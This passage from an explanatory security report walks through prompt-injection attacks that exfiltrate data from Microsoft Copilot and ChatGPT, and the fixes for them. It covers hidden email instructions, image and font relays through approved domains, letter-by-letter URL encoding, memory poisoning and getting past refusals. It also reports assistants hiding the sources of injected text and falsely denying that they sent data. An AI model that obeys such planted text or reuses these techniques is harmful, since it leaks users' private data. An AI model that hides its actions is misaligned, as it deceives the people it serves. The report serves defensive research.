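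This gap was enough for a one-click theft. It was clearly a bypass, because the filter was meant to remove outside links and one got through. It may also have bypassed the 2024 fix, after which Rehberger saw that links had disappeared from Copilot's answers. That fix was probably the same filter, but Microsoft never told him what it had changed, so this is not certain.

The attack still needed a click, and some users might ignore or distrust an unexpected link. Aim removed that need by having Copilot display an image instead. Images can also be written in reference style, and the filter missed those too. Microsoft lists human approval as a safeguard for actions that could send content out, such as sending an email. Loading an image can also send content out, but the browser does it without asking the user.

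Aim also wrote in the email that the recipient should never mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot then left the email out of the sources for its answer, so the victim had no sign of where the instructions came from.

### The approved service that passed the request on

Aim could now make Copilot produce an image address containing stolen data, but the page's Content Security Policy stopped the browser from contacting Aim's server. Bing Chat's policy in 2023 had allowed images from four addresses. The Microsoft 365 Copilot policy that Aim published had 29 distinct entries, and several covered every subdomain of a domain.

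Aim searched the approved domains for a service that would forward a request. It first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites and shared files. SharePoint could fetch content from an outside address to embed in a site, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim then found a Teams service that also fetched content from outside addresses and didn't require the victim to accept an invitation.

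In Ana's case, the image address would point to Teams and include the attacker's address, which would end with the code 493817. Her browser would check that Teams is on the list and send the request. The Teams server would then request the attacker's address, and the code would appear in the attacker's log.

The browser enforced the policy correctly, but Microsoft had approved a service that would contact any server on request, so the attacker could use it as a relay. In the Azure attacks on ChatGPT, the attacker rented space on an approved domain and read its logs. Here the attacker didn't need an account with the approved service, because Teams delivered the data.

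### From the January report to the June disclosure

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security issues around the flaw in May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft completed the patch in May. The fix ran on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The catalogue entry and Aim's research came out on 11 June.

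Gruss considered five months very long for a fix of this kind. He thought it took that long partly because the flaw was so new that involving the right teams and explaining it to them took time. Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing. Neither Gruss nor Microsoft has described the issues found in May, so it is unclear whether they were bypasses of the April fix or separate flaws nearby.

No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, Aim knew of no victims, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft was well placed to check, because any theft through Teams would have passed through its servers, but none of these accounts describes how it checked.

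Microsoft and Aim differ on how serious the theft could have been. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* says EchoLeak could leak "limited data" under certain conditions. Aim's Ravia says it could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the attack did not give the attacker free access to the victim's mailbox but did tell Copilot to choose the most sensitive item it had.

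### Which defences might have stopped it

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, present a case study of the attack and propose defences. They took their account from Aim Labs and other public sources and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm Aim's findings. They also report that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from content that comes from outside, but they cite no source for this.

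Their table compares eight defences with the steps of the attack. The last column shows whether they expect each defence to prevent a theft that requires no click.

| Defence | How it would work | Expected to prevent zero-click theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating inputs | Mark outside text and tell the model not to obey it | No |
| Internal sources by default | Use outside emails only when the user asks for them | No |
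| Restricted answer format | Allow only approved kinds of text and formatting | No |
| Address lists | Remove links to domains that are not approved | Yes |
| Strict Content Security Policy | Let the browser contact only a few necessary addresses | Yes |
| Signed image proxy | Load images only through a server that requires a valid signature | Yes |
| Human approval | Ask a person before outside content can cause an action | Yes |
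| Monitoring outgoing data | Scan for private information and suspicious addresses | No |

A note to the original comparison mentions "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere in the paper that they ran no experiments, so the answers are predictions. One answer also conflicts with their argument that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That argument is convincing, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives. However, users would lose some useful answers, and an attacker could still try to plant text in a source that Copilot trusts.

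They are confident in a strict Content Security Policy, but it would have stopped EchoLeak only if Microsoft had also excluded every service that fetches outside addresses. They recommend approving only the company's own addresses, and Teams could have qualified because it belongs to Microsoft. A signed proxy has a better chance, since the model could not produce a valid signature for an address it had just made up.

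Microsoft's own method for separating inputs is called Spotlighting. Microsoft describes three versions, which put random markers around outside text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it. In each version, Copilot's model has standing instructions not to obey the marked text. Microsoft classes all three as probabilistic defences.

Copilot's Content Security Policies remained a weak point after the EchoLeak fix. In October 2025, Rehberger reported a zero-click leak through a new feature that displayed web pages inside the chat. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains that the feature removed ordinary image tags, but a page could still request a font from an outside server, with stolen data in the font's address. The policies differed between the sites that hosted Copilot and were even looser for fonts than for images. Microsoft finished fixing this leak in March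 2026.

### Links inside diagrams

Another researcher, Adam Logue, found that Copilot could also display a link inside a diagram. Copilot supported Mermaid, a text notation that software turns into diagrams. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) reports that Logue told Microsoft about the flaw on 15 August 2025 and that Microsoft had fixed it by September. Logue published his findings in October.

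Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes an attack that began with an Excel spreadsheet containing instructions in white text on several sheets. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot instead retrieved the user's recent emails and converted them into hexadecimal, a code that uses only digits and the letters A to F. It then drew a diagram that looked like a login button and put the encoded emails into the button's link. Clicking the button sent the emails to the attacker's server.

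According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Microsoft stopped users from interacting with dynamic content in Mermaid diagrams. Copilot could still draw a diagram, but the user could no longer click a link inside it. Logue received no reward because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside Microsoft's bounty programme at the time.

Logue's diagram was probably a new channel. EchoLeak's reference-style link appeared in the ordinary text of an answer, where Microsoft was already trying to remove outside links. Logue's link was part of a diagram, which a different component displayed, and there is no evidence that the link filter checked diagrams. If it did check them and missed the button, the attack was a bypass.

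In either case, the user had to click a fake login button, whereas EchoLeak only required the user to ask an ordinary question. A careful user could therefore avoid the diagram attack more easily, but it could still steal whole emails from someone who believed the button was real.

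## ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and OpenAI's public-URL rule, June 2025 to 2026

EchoLeak and the image attacks on ChatGPT relied on the victim's browser to send out the stolen data. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware made OpenAI's servers send the data instead. Their attack, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode OpenAI had launched that February, which spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and documents and then writes a report. Users can also connect Deep Research to accounts such as Gmail so that it can read their email.

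Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration in which an attacker sends the victim an email about a company restructuring. The email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and home address in another email, add them to a URL and open it, supposedly to look the employee up in a public directory. The attack begins when the victim asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails. Deep Research reads both emails and opens the URL, which sends the employee's details to the attacker's server.

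The first versions of the email failed. Deep Research refused direct requests to send personal data to an outside address, and it searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. Radware then named the browsing tool in the email and told the assistant to retry whenever a request failed. This sometimes worked, but in other cases the assistant left out the personal data. The final version asked for the data in Base64, an easily reversed encoding that makes text look like a random string, and presented this as a security measure. This version succeeded in all of Radware's repeated tests.

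Radware thinks this worked because the model encoded the data first, so the software that made the request received only a string that looked harmless. The excuse about security may also have made the model more likely to include the data. The model's early refusals did not protect users from an attacker with time to experiment.

### A request from OpenAI's servers

The request never passed through the victim's browser, so neither a Content Security Policy nor an employer's network filter could stop it. The victim saw no image or link. Radware (2025) called ShadowLeak the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data, though Schwartzman had already sent personal details through ChatGPT's browsing tool in 2024. His attack required victims to paste the attacker's text into ChatGPT, whereas ShadowLeak's victims only had to receive an email and ask ChatGPT for a report.

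In Schwartzman's tests, ChatGPT opened only addresses already in the conversation. Radware saw no similar limit on where Deep Research could send a request, although some requests failed unpredictably. OpenAI therefore seems to have released Deep Research without a check that its older browsing tool had, much as it had released its phone and desktop apps without url_safe.

Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. It stopped working in early August, but OpenAI did not tell Radware about the fix until 3 September. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT now opened URLs only exactly as it had received them and refused to add anything to them, even on explicit instructions, so it would no longer attach an employee's name to the attacker's URL.

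### One address for each character

On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI confirmed the fix, Radware reported a way round it. In the new attack, ZombieAgent, the planted email contained all 37 addresses ChatGPT would need, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT found the private data, converted it to lower case and opened the matching addresses one after another. To steal Ana's login code, 493817, it would open the address for 4, then the address for 9, and so on. The attacker would read the code from the order of the requests.

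Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also made a version with a separate address for each character in each position. A 4 in first place, for example, had a different address from a 4 in second place. A block of ten characters needs 360 such addresses for letters and digits alone.

OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak by banning ChatGPT from changing URLs. ZombieAgent bypassed this rule by getting data out without changing any. Rehberger had used the same idea against url_safe in 2023. Schwartzman had also reported it to OpenAI as the rule's main weakness more than a year before OpenAI adopted the rule. The rule did slow data theft, since ZombieAgent sent one character at a time, while ShadowLeak could send a full name and address in one request.

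Bugcrowd, which receives vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after Radware reported it.

### Memory and connected accounts

OpenAI had also tried to keep ChatGPT's memory separate from connected accounts, which made it harder for a planted email to leave lasting instructions. Once ChatGPT had used a connected account, it could not use its memory in the same chat. It also would not open an attacker's URL stored in its memory.

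The separation worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory first and open a connected account afterwards. Radware put instructions in a shared file that made ChatGPT store two rules in memory when the victim gave it the file. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find an email from the attacker with a particular subject and follow its instructions. It was also to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The list of web addresses stayed in the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory did not apply.

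OpenAI probably let ChatGPT keep using Gmail after reading a memory because blocking access for the rest of the chat would force many people to choose between the two features.

Radware used the same access in two other ways. In one demonstration, ChatGPT sent the email addresses it found in the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the malicious email to each of them. In another, Radware altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to misleading medical advice. No check on outgoing URLs could have prevented the second attack, because it sent no data out.

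### How much a choice of address can carry

If ChatGPT may open any one of N addresses, each request reveals which one it chose and so carries log₂(N) bits. With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits.

A six-digit code has a million possible values. ZombieAgent would need six requests to send one, one for each digit. A more efficient encoding could use all 37 addresses and need only four requests, since 37⁴ is about 1.87 million. With 1,000 addresses, two requests in a known order can represent any six-digit code, because 1,000 × 1,000 is a million. For Ana's code, ChatGPT would open address number 493 and then number 817.

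The table gives the minimum number of requests needed to carry a six-digit code and a random 40-character key of uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits. The key holds about 238 bits.

| Addresses available | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 239 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 72 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 24 |
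| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 12 |

These numbers hold only if the model always picks the right address and the attacker can recover the order of the requests. The model does make mistakes, as it did in Schwartzman's tests.

Cutting the number of available addresses does little, because an attacker with a thousand addresses instead of a million only has to make twice as many requests. Limiting requests is more effective. Ten requests per prompt, as in Schwartzman's tests, would limit an attacker with 37 addresses to about 52 bits, which is enough for a login code but much too little for the key.

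### Addresses a crawler has already seen

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter rule. ChatGPT automatically fetches an address only if an independent crawler, a program that finds and records public web pages, has already seen that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has not recorded the address, OpenAI's software either has ChatGPT try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and asks before fetching it.

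This rule avoids two weaknesses of the earlier checks. The attacks through Azure storage worked because url_safe accepted every address on a whole domain, but an Azure address with Ana's code added would not be in the crawler's records. ZombieAgent worked because ChatGPT accepted any address it had received, even from an attacker's email, whereas under the new rule appearing in an email is not enough to make an address safe.

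Rehberger dates the new checks to around August 2025, yet ZombieAgent still worked that September with addresses Radware had made up for the attack. The crawler rule probably did not yet apply to the tool that opened them. The December fix may have extended the rule to that tool, but neither OpenAI nor Radware has confirmed this.

OpenAI promises only that the rule prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It does not promise that a page is trustworthy, that it contains no harmful instructions or that browsing is safe in general. The word "quietly" also limits the promise, because a user can still read the warning and open the link anyway.

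Even within these limits, the promise does not rule out leaks, because the model's choice among public addresses can still reveal private data. OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this and, according to Embrace The Red, highlights the trick of using one address per letter.

The attacker now has to get those addresses into OpenAI's index. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit. The attacker could plant an instruction that matches each page to a character, or, with thousands of pages, to longer pieces of information. Tenable had already done this on a small scale with Bing.

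Rehberger also believes that ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the chat. If so, an attacker who persuades someone to paste in a prompt can include a list of addresses in it without getting them indexed.

He still considers the rule a significant improvement, and it does make long secrets harder to steal. An attacker could once put a whole API key into one address, but sending a 40-character key with 37 public pages would take at least 46 requests. A login code takes far fewer, so the rule protects it much less.

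### A ban on repeat visits

Rehberger suggested preventing an agent from visiting the same full address twice in one session. OpenAI could also store each page for a few minutes and reuse the copy, so the attacker's server would receive only the first request. He had not recently tested whether ChatGPT already did either.

A ban on reusing addresses would make it difficult to steal long texts. With one address per character, ChatGPT could not spell "hello", because it would need the address for *l* twice. Radware's position-numbered addresses would avoid this, but the attacker would need a separate set of 37 addresses for each position in the text, so a 200-character message would require 7,400 indexed pages.

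Short secrets would remain easy to steal under a ban on repeat visits. An attacker could use six sets of ten addresses, one for each position in the code, to send any six-digit code without visiting an address twice. With 1,000 addresses and two ordered requests, each carrying three digits, the ban would block only codes whose two halves are identical, such as 493493, leaving 999,000 of the million possible codes exposed. A ban that lasts one session would also be less effective against an attacker who has planted a memory, because each new chat would allow another set of visits.

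The letter-by-letter trick also worked on Anthropic's Claude as late as July 2026 (Willison, 2026), until Anthropic stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links inside pages it had fetched.

### Images in page summaries

In spring 2026 the security company Permiso found that ChatGPT was still loading images from an attacker's storage account. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes an attack that starts when someone uses Firefox's option to have ChatGPT summarise a web page. Instructions on the page make ChatGPT end its summary with a fake security alert that contains a link or an image. The image can be a QR code, which the victim scans with a phone, so the destination never appears on the computer.

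ChatGPT displayed the images automatically, even when their URLs went through a link shortener. Each request gave the attacker the victim's IP address, some browser details and the time ChatGPT produced the answer. Permiso did not show that the attack could steal anything from the conversation.

The finding does not contradict OpenAI's promise, because a fixed image address contains no private data, but it raises doubts about how widely OpenAI had applied the rule. A crawler is unlikely to have indexed a newly created image in a private storage account, so the page summary feature may have lacked the check or accepted addresses from the page the user asked about. If an attacker could also make ChatGPT choose between several such images, the choice could reveal private information.

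Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce it. Permiso sent a more detailed report on 1 May, which was first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of someone else's earlier report. Permiso published its research on 29 May. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* found no sign of a fix at that point.

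### Two exits from the code environment

The public-URL rule governs the web addresses that ChatGPT fetches. ChatGPT can also run Python programs in a container, an isolated Linux environment with no direct internet access. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published in March 2026, Check Point Research showed that data could leave this container through domain-name lookups.

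To connect to a website, a program first looks up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The request passes through a chain of servers to the one responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run. OpenAI had blocked connections from the container to outside sites but still allowed these lookups. If a program in Ana's chat looked up a name that began with 493817 and ended with the attacker's domain, the attacker would receive the code as part of the request, without the program having to open a web page. The lookup servers acted as a relay, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

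The attack required the victim to paste a malicious prompt into ChatGPT or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions. Check Point suggested that an attacker could advertise such a prompt as a productivity aid or a trick for unlocking paid features, so the user would expect it to contain strange text.

In one demonstration, Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, and ChatGPT gave its assessment. Meanwhile, the patient's name and the assessment went to Check Point's server. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed the container could not send anything out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval.

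An attacker could also send short commands into the container in the replies to the lookups, run them there and receive the results. These commands did not go through the model, so its safety training could not stop them.

OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026 and told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, without saying when. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* reports no sign that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

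The lookups were a new channel for leaking data. OpenAI's January promise concerned URLs and remained true, but ChatGPT could still leak whole summaries of a conversation until OpenAI fixed the problem in February, 23 days after publishing the promise.

Check Point later found another way to get data out of the same container. Programs in it sometimes need additional software, which OpenAI supplied through an internal package service so that the container did not need internet access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (2026) explains that a container could attach notes to items in this service and that containers belonging to other accounts could read them. Longer data could be split across several notes.

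The attacker did not need a server. They used their own ChatGPT account to leave a command in the notes, and a planted instruction made the victim's ChatGPT look for it. In Check Point's demonstration, the victim sent one ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, but also retrieved email data from the victim's Gmail account and left it in the notes for the attacker's account to collect. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver the planted instruction: a pasted prompt, a shared conversation and a custom GPT.

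OpenAI had shut down the package service involved by the time Check Point finished its report, and the news came out in September 2026. The data went from one customer's container to another's without leaving OpenAI's systems, so a check on outside addresses could not have stopped the theft. As in the Azure attacks, the attacker could read what other people sent to a trusted service.

### Lockdown Mode and HTML previews

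By then, OpenAI had begun offering Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off many channels at once. OpenAI introduced it for business customers in February 2026, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage*, and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* lists features that the setting limits or turns off, including live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, live connections to other accounts and file downloads.

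Willison (2026) observed that offering such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, who may accept losing some features.

Check Point found a way out of Lockdown Mode through HTML previews, a feature that turns code in a ChatGPT answer into a working web page. The preview runs in a sandbox, a restricted frame that can't access the user's ChatGPT data or contact outside servers without permission. ChatGPT also blocked direct attempts by the preview to open a new window. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the sandbox still permitted pop-up windows. A page could create another frame inside the preview, where the block did not apply, and from there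 open a window that had none of the sandbox's restrictions.

An attacker could use this to steal chat data, and in ChatGPT's desktop app the theft required no click. The attack could begin with a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. The new window could also show a fake ChatGPT update to trick the victim into installing malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

The pop-up window was a bypass because OpenAI had designed Lockdown Mode to limit outgoing requests in general. It would count as a new channel if OpenAI had promised only to block images or web searches. A broad restriction protects users more than a fix for one channel, but it has to cover every feature that can make a request.

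A month later the security company Parameter found another flaw involving previews, which let an attacker take over someone's ChatGPT account through a shared link. This was an ordinary web flaw that required no prompt injection, so the attack would have worked even if ChatGPT had refused every planted instruction. In July, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had reported that a single phishing link could let attackers create malicious agents in another part of ChatGPT.

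*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains how Parameter's attack worked. The attacker published a ChatGPT conversation containing a graph and an HTML preview. To draw the graph, ChatGPT loaded the MathLive mathematics library into its main page. MathLive accepted certain messages without checking where they came from, so the preview could send it HTML from inside the sandbox. MathLive then added that HTML to the main page, outside the sandbox.

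ChatGPT's Content Security Policy blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube service repeated part of the requested address at the start of its reply, and the browser ran that reply as a script. Goyal could put his own code into a YouTube address and run it on ChatGPT's page with the victim's login. The code could list the victim's conversations, read private ones and send their contents to an outside server. As with EchoLeak, the attack relied on a service on an approved domain.

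In one version, the victim had to open the link and click a preview button. In another, the preview opened automatically, so opening the link was enough. Check Point told The Hacker News that this flaw and the one it had found were different vulnerabilities in the same component.

Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI confirmed it three days later, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). OpenAI fixed it on 26 October and paid Parameter $5,000. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) thought the payment was a bit low for such a serious vulnerability.

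## Link attacks on Copilot that returned after fixes, January to August 2026

Between January and August 2026 the security company Varonis published three attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. In each, the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and the link contained the attacker's instructions. During the same months Microsoft finished fixing Copirate 365, the group of attacks in which Rehberger leaked data through web fonts. Those attacks began with a shared document instead of a link.

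More than 80 products are called Copilot, according to Embrace The Red, and their protections differ. Reprompt and CoSnitch worked against Copilot Personal, the consumer chatbot. SearchLeak and most of Copirate worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version that EchoLeak had attacked a year earlier.

### How a link becomes a prompt

Copilot, like ChatGPT, accepted a prompt through a field called q in its web address. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that Copilot Personal treated text in this field as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Varonis calls the abuse of such a field "parameter-to-prompt injection".

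A link takes the attacker less work than a planted email. EchoLeak's email had to get past a classifier and then match a question the victim asked. Text in the link's q field enters the chat as the user's own message, so the software has no outside document to filter or mark as untrusted. If the victim clicks the link, Copilot opens in a browser where they are already logged in and starts on the attacker's request. Email filters that look for suspicious domains are unlikely to stop the link, because it leads to Microsoft.

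This route is also easier to block than most, because the software around the model can detect when text came from a link. It can put the text in the input box and wait for the user to press Enter. Ana could then read the prompt before sending it, and a single click would no longer be enough to start the theft.

### Reprompt and the second request

Varonis first told Copilot to add the user's name to a web address on an outside server and open it. Two safeguards stopped this. Copilot usually would not open an address without a good reason, and when it did, it might first remove or change sensitive data in the address.

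The researchers gave Copilot a reason to open a web address by turning the request into a puzzle. In their prompt, they wrote the parts of the address, including the user's name, in the style of a short computer program, and asked Copilot to join them and identify the picture at that address. Copilot opened the address as a step in solving the puzzle.

The safeguard removed sensitive data only from the first web request, so Varonis added an instruction to make every request twice and compare the results. In its published test, the attack was meant to make Copilot send an invented secret phrase, which appeared only in the second request.

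Varonis inferred how the check worked from Copilot's behaviour, and its explanation that Microsoft limited the check to save time is a guess. The test still shows a more serious weakness than a filter that sometimes misses, because repeating the request itself got the data past the check. Radware's ShadowLeak email had also told ChatGPT to retry, but only because some requests failed unpredictably.

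Up to this point the attack could carry out only one query, and anyone who inspected the link could see what data it would take. Varonis solved both problems by using the link only to start the exchange and having its server answer each of Copilot's requests with a new instruction. Copilot first sent the user's local time, and the server's replies then instructed it to send the location, whatever it had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation, in that order. Rehberger had controlled ChatGPT in a similar way through pages on GitHub, but he needed a different site to collect the data, whereas Varonis's server could both give the instructions and collect the data.

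The theft continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers extracted the target's name, location, and details of specific events from the chat history.

TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) confirms that Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January 2026. The other dates are less certain. A small website, uinat.pages.dev, gives 13 January for the patch and August 2025 for Varonis's report, but it also dates the public disclosure to 1 February, more than two weeks after Ars Technica covered the attack.

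Reprompt also may not have an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The most likely candidate by date is CVE-2026-24307, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4313 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2026) dates to 22 January. However, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) assigns that number to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Varonis says Reprompt did not affect customers of that product. Positive Technologies also credits the discovery to someone using the name Es7Evam and one other person, without mentioning Varonis. The number may well belong to a different flaw, in which case its severity score of 9.3 does not apply to Reprompt.

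### Copirate 365, an attack without a link

Rehberger had reported the font leak on 16 October 2025, three months before the Reprompt patch. In his demonstration, the victim opens a shared Word document and types a greeting to Copilot. Instructions in the document make Copilot find an email containing a code and build a small web page that requests a font from an address containing the email's text.

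By default, Copilot showed the code of such a page, and the browser requested the font only when the user switched to the preview. Rehberger added an instruction to the document to show the preview, and Copilot switched to it without a click. The attack worked in Word on the desktop and in the online versions of Word and Excel.

The preview removed ordinary images, so Rehberger had asked Copilot to write a page that tried every possible method of loading an outside file, looking for one that could send data out. A background image set in the page's style sheet loaded. The Content Security Policy still limited where that image could come from, but its long list of approved domains included Microsoft test environments, entries containing what appeared to be employees' user names, and subdomains of azureedge.net, a Microsoft hosting domain where customers could control their own addresses. Rehberger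 concluded that nobody was controlling the list closely. He did not need any of those entries, because the policy let fonts load directly from his own server.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had also gained a memory feature in 2025, which was on by default. Rehberger used it to make the theft permanent by hiding an instruction in the middle of a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot ended it by asking whether the information had been helpful, and a reply of yes or no made Copilot store the attacker's rule in memory. Rehberger calls this technique delayed tool invocation. The planted text triggers an action only after the user's next message, which often gets it past safeguards. From then on, whenever the user gave Copilot a password or code, Copilot displayed a page that leaked the secret through a font request.

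The memory attack was reported as fixed on 6 December 2025, but Microsoft did not finish closing the font channel until 5 March 2026, 140 days after the first report. Rehberger thinks the memory fix consisted mostly of further model training and filters on incoming text. If so, it made planting a memory harder but not impossible. He also found that, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory left no entries in the audit log. A company therefore could not use that log to check whether an attacker had planted a memory.

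Reprompt relied on prompts in links and Copirate relied on fonts, so blocking one method would not have stopped the other attack. Microsoft had dealt with both attacks by early March, but SearchLeak later combined a prompt in a link with another gap in a Content Security Policy.

### SearchLeak's three stages

The SearchLeak attack targeted Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a user's email, calendar and company files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses that the attack used in turn.

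The first was the q field, which was meant to hold an Enterprise Search query in everyday language, but Copilot also followed any instructions in it. The researchers knew the trick from Copilot Personal and were surprised that it worked in the workplace product, which they expected to have additional guardrails. Varonis had said in January that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. That may have been true of the complete attack, but the workplace product had the same kind of entry point.

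The attacker's link contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines can be sensitive because many services put login codes in them. The tool's limited abilities gave little protection, because it could still search private data, which was what the attacker needed.

The next flaw was in the timing of a safeguard. Copilot's answers could contain HTML, the code that web pages are made of, and a browser would act on it. To prevent this, Microsoft wrapped each answer in a marker that makes the browser display code as plain text. But Copilot shows its answers gradually as the model writes them, and the safeguard ran only once an answer was complete. By then, the browser had already treated an image tag in the answer as a real image and requested it.

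This is a race condition, meaning the result depends on which of two events happens first. Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak did not require an image written in an unusual format, because the safeguard covered the image but acted too late. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of an answer before the browser displays it.

The last obstacle was the Content Security Policy, which stopped the browser from loading images from the attacker's server but allowed them from any address under bing.com. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a web address the user supplies, and Bing's server fetches that picture. The attacker could therefore make the browser send Bing a request containing the attacker's address and the stolen subject line, and Bing would pass the subject line to the attacker's server.

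Suppose a bank has sent Ana an email with the subject "Your login code is 493817". She clicks the attacker's link, and Copilot searches her mailbox and begins an answer containing an image. Her browser checks that bing.com is on its list of allowed sites and sends the request to Bing. Bing then requests the image from the attacker's server, at an address that includes the subject line, and the attacker reads the code in the server's log. Ana may notice Copilot working briefly and then see an odd answer, but the attacker already has the code by then.

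Web developers have known for well over a decade about server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. EchoLeak had used Teams as this kind of relay, and Bing Chat's policy already allowed images from www.bing.com in 2023. SearchLeak is the first known attack on Copilot to use Bing's image search as the relay.

The attack depended on all three weaknesses. If Copilot had not followed the text in the link, it would not have searched the mailbox or written the image tag. If the safeguard had acted in time, the browser would have shown the tag as text instead of requesting the image. If Bing had not fetched outside addresses, the policy would have stopped the image request from reaching the attacker.

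This gave Microsoft three places to break the chain, but fixing only one would have left the other two open to other attackers. For instance, an attacker who could no longer use a link might have planted the same instructions in an email. Varonis does not say which of the three Microsoft fixed. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more attacks on Copilot, similar to one another and together called ReLeak.

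Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42824, appeared on 4 June and described the flaw as already fully mitigated. Varonis published its account on 15 June but did not say when it had reported the flaw to Microsoft, so it is unclear how long the repair took or whether Microsoft knew about SearchLeak when it patched Reprompt.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10. The score is that low partly because the victim has to click and the attack reads data without changing it. Varonis's example sends the subject line of one email. The company's longer list of what an attacker could take, including salary data and acquisition plans, follows from what Copilot can search.

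### CoSnitch and the field Copilot disclosed

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) tested Copilot Personal again. By then, text in the q field only filled the input box, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers asked Copilot whether anything could make the prompt run by itself.

Copilot answered that this was impossible because a prompt needs a user's intent. The researchers asked why, then used the technical explanation in each refusal to ask a narrower question. They asked how Copilot's links are built and what happens when a page opens with text already in the box. Eventually Copilot named a second, undocumented field. It described how the field had once made prompts run automatically, and it listed the protections that had supposedly disabled the field.

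Varonis built a link with both fields, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened. Copilot had correctly described what the field did, but its claim that the field no longer worked was false. Varonis does not explain where Copilot's information about the field came from. A chatbot can easily invent a plausible technical detail, so the conversation would have proved little without the working link.

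Varonis calls this method meta-hacking and expects it to work on other AI agents. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* notes that Microsoft has not revealed its fix and speculates that Copilot may now be instructed not to explain its guardrails. Such an instruction could not have been enough by itself, because Varonis published the name of the field in its report and anyone could have used it without asking Copilot.

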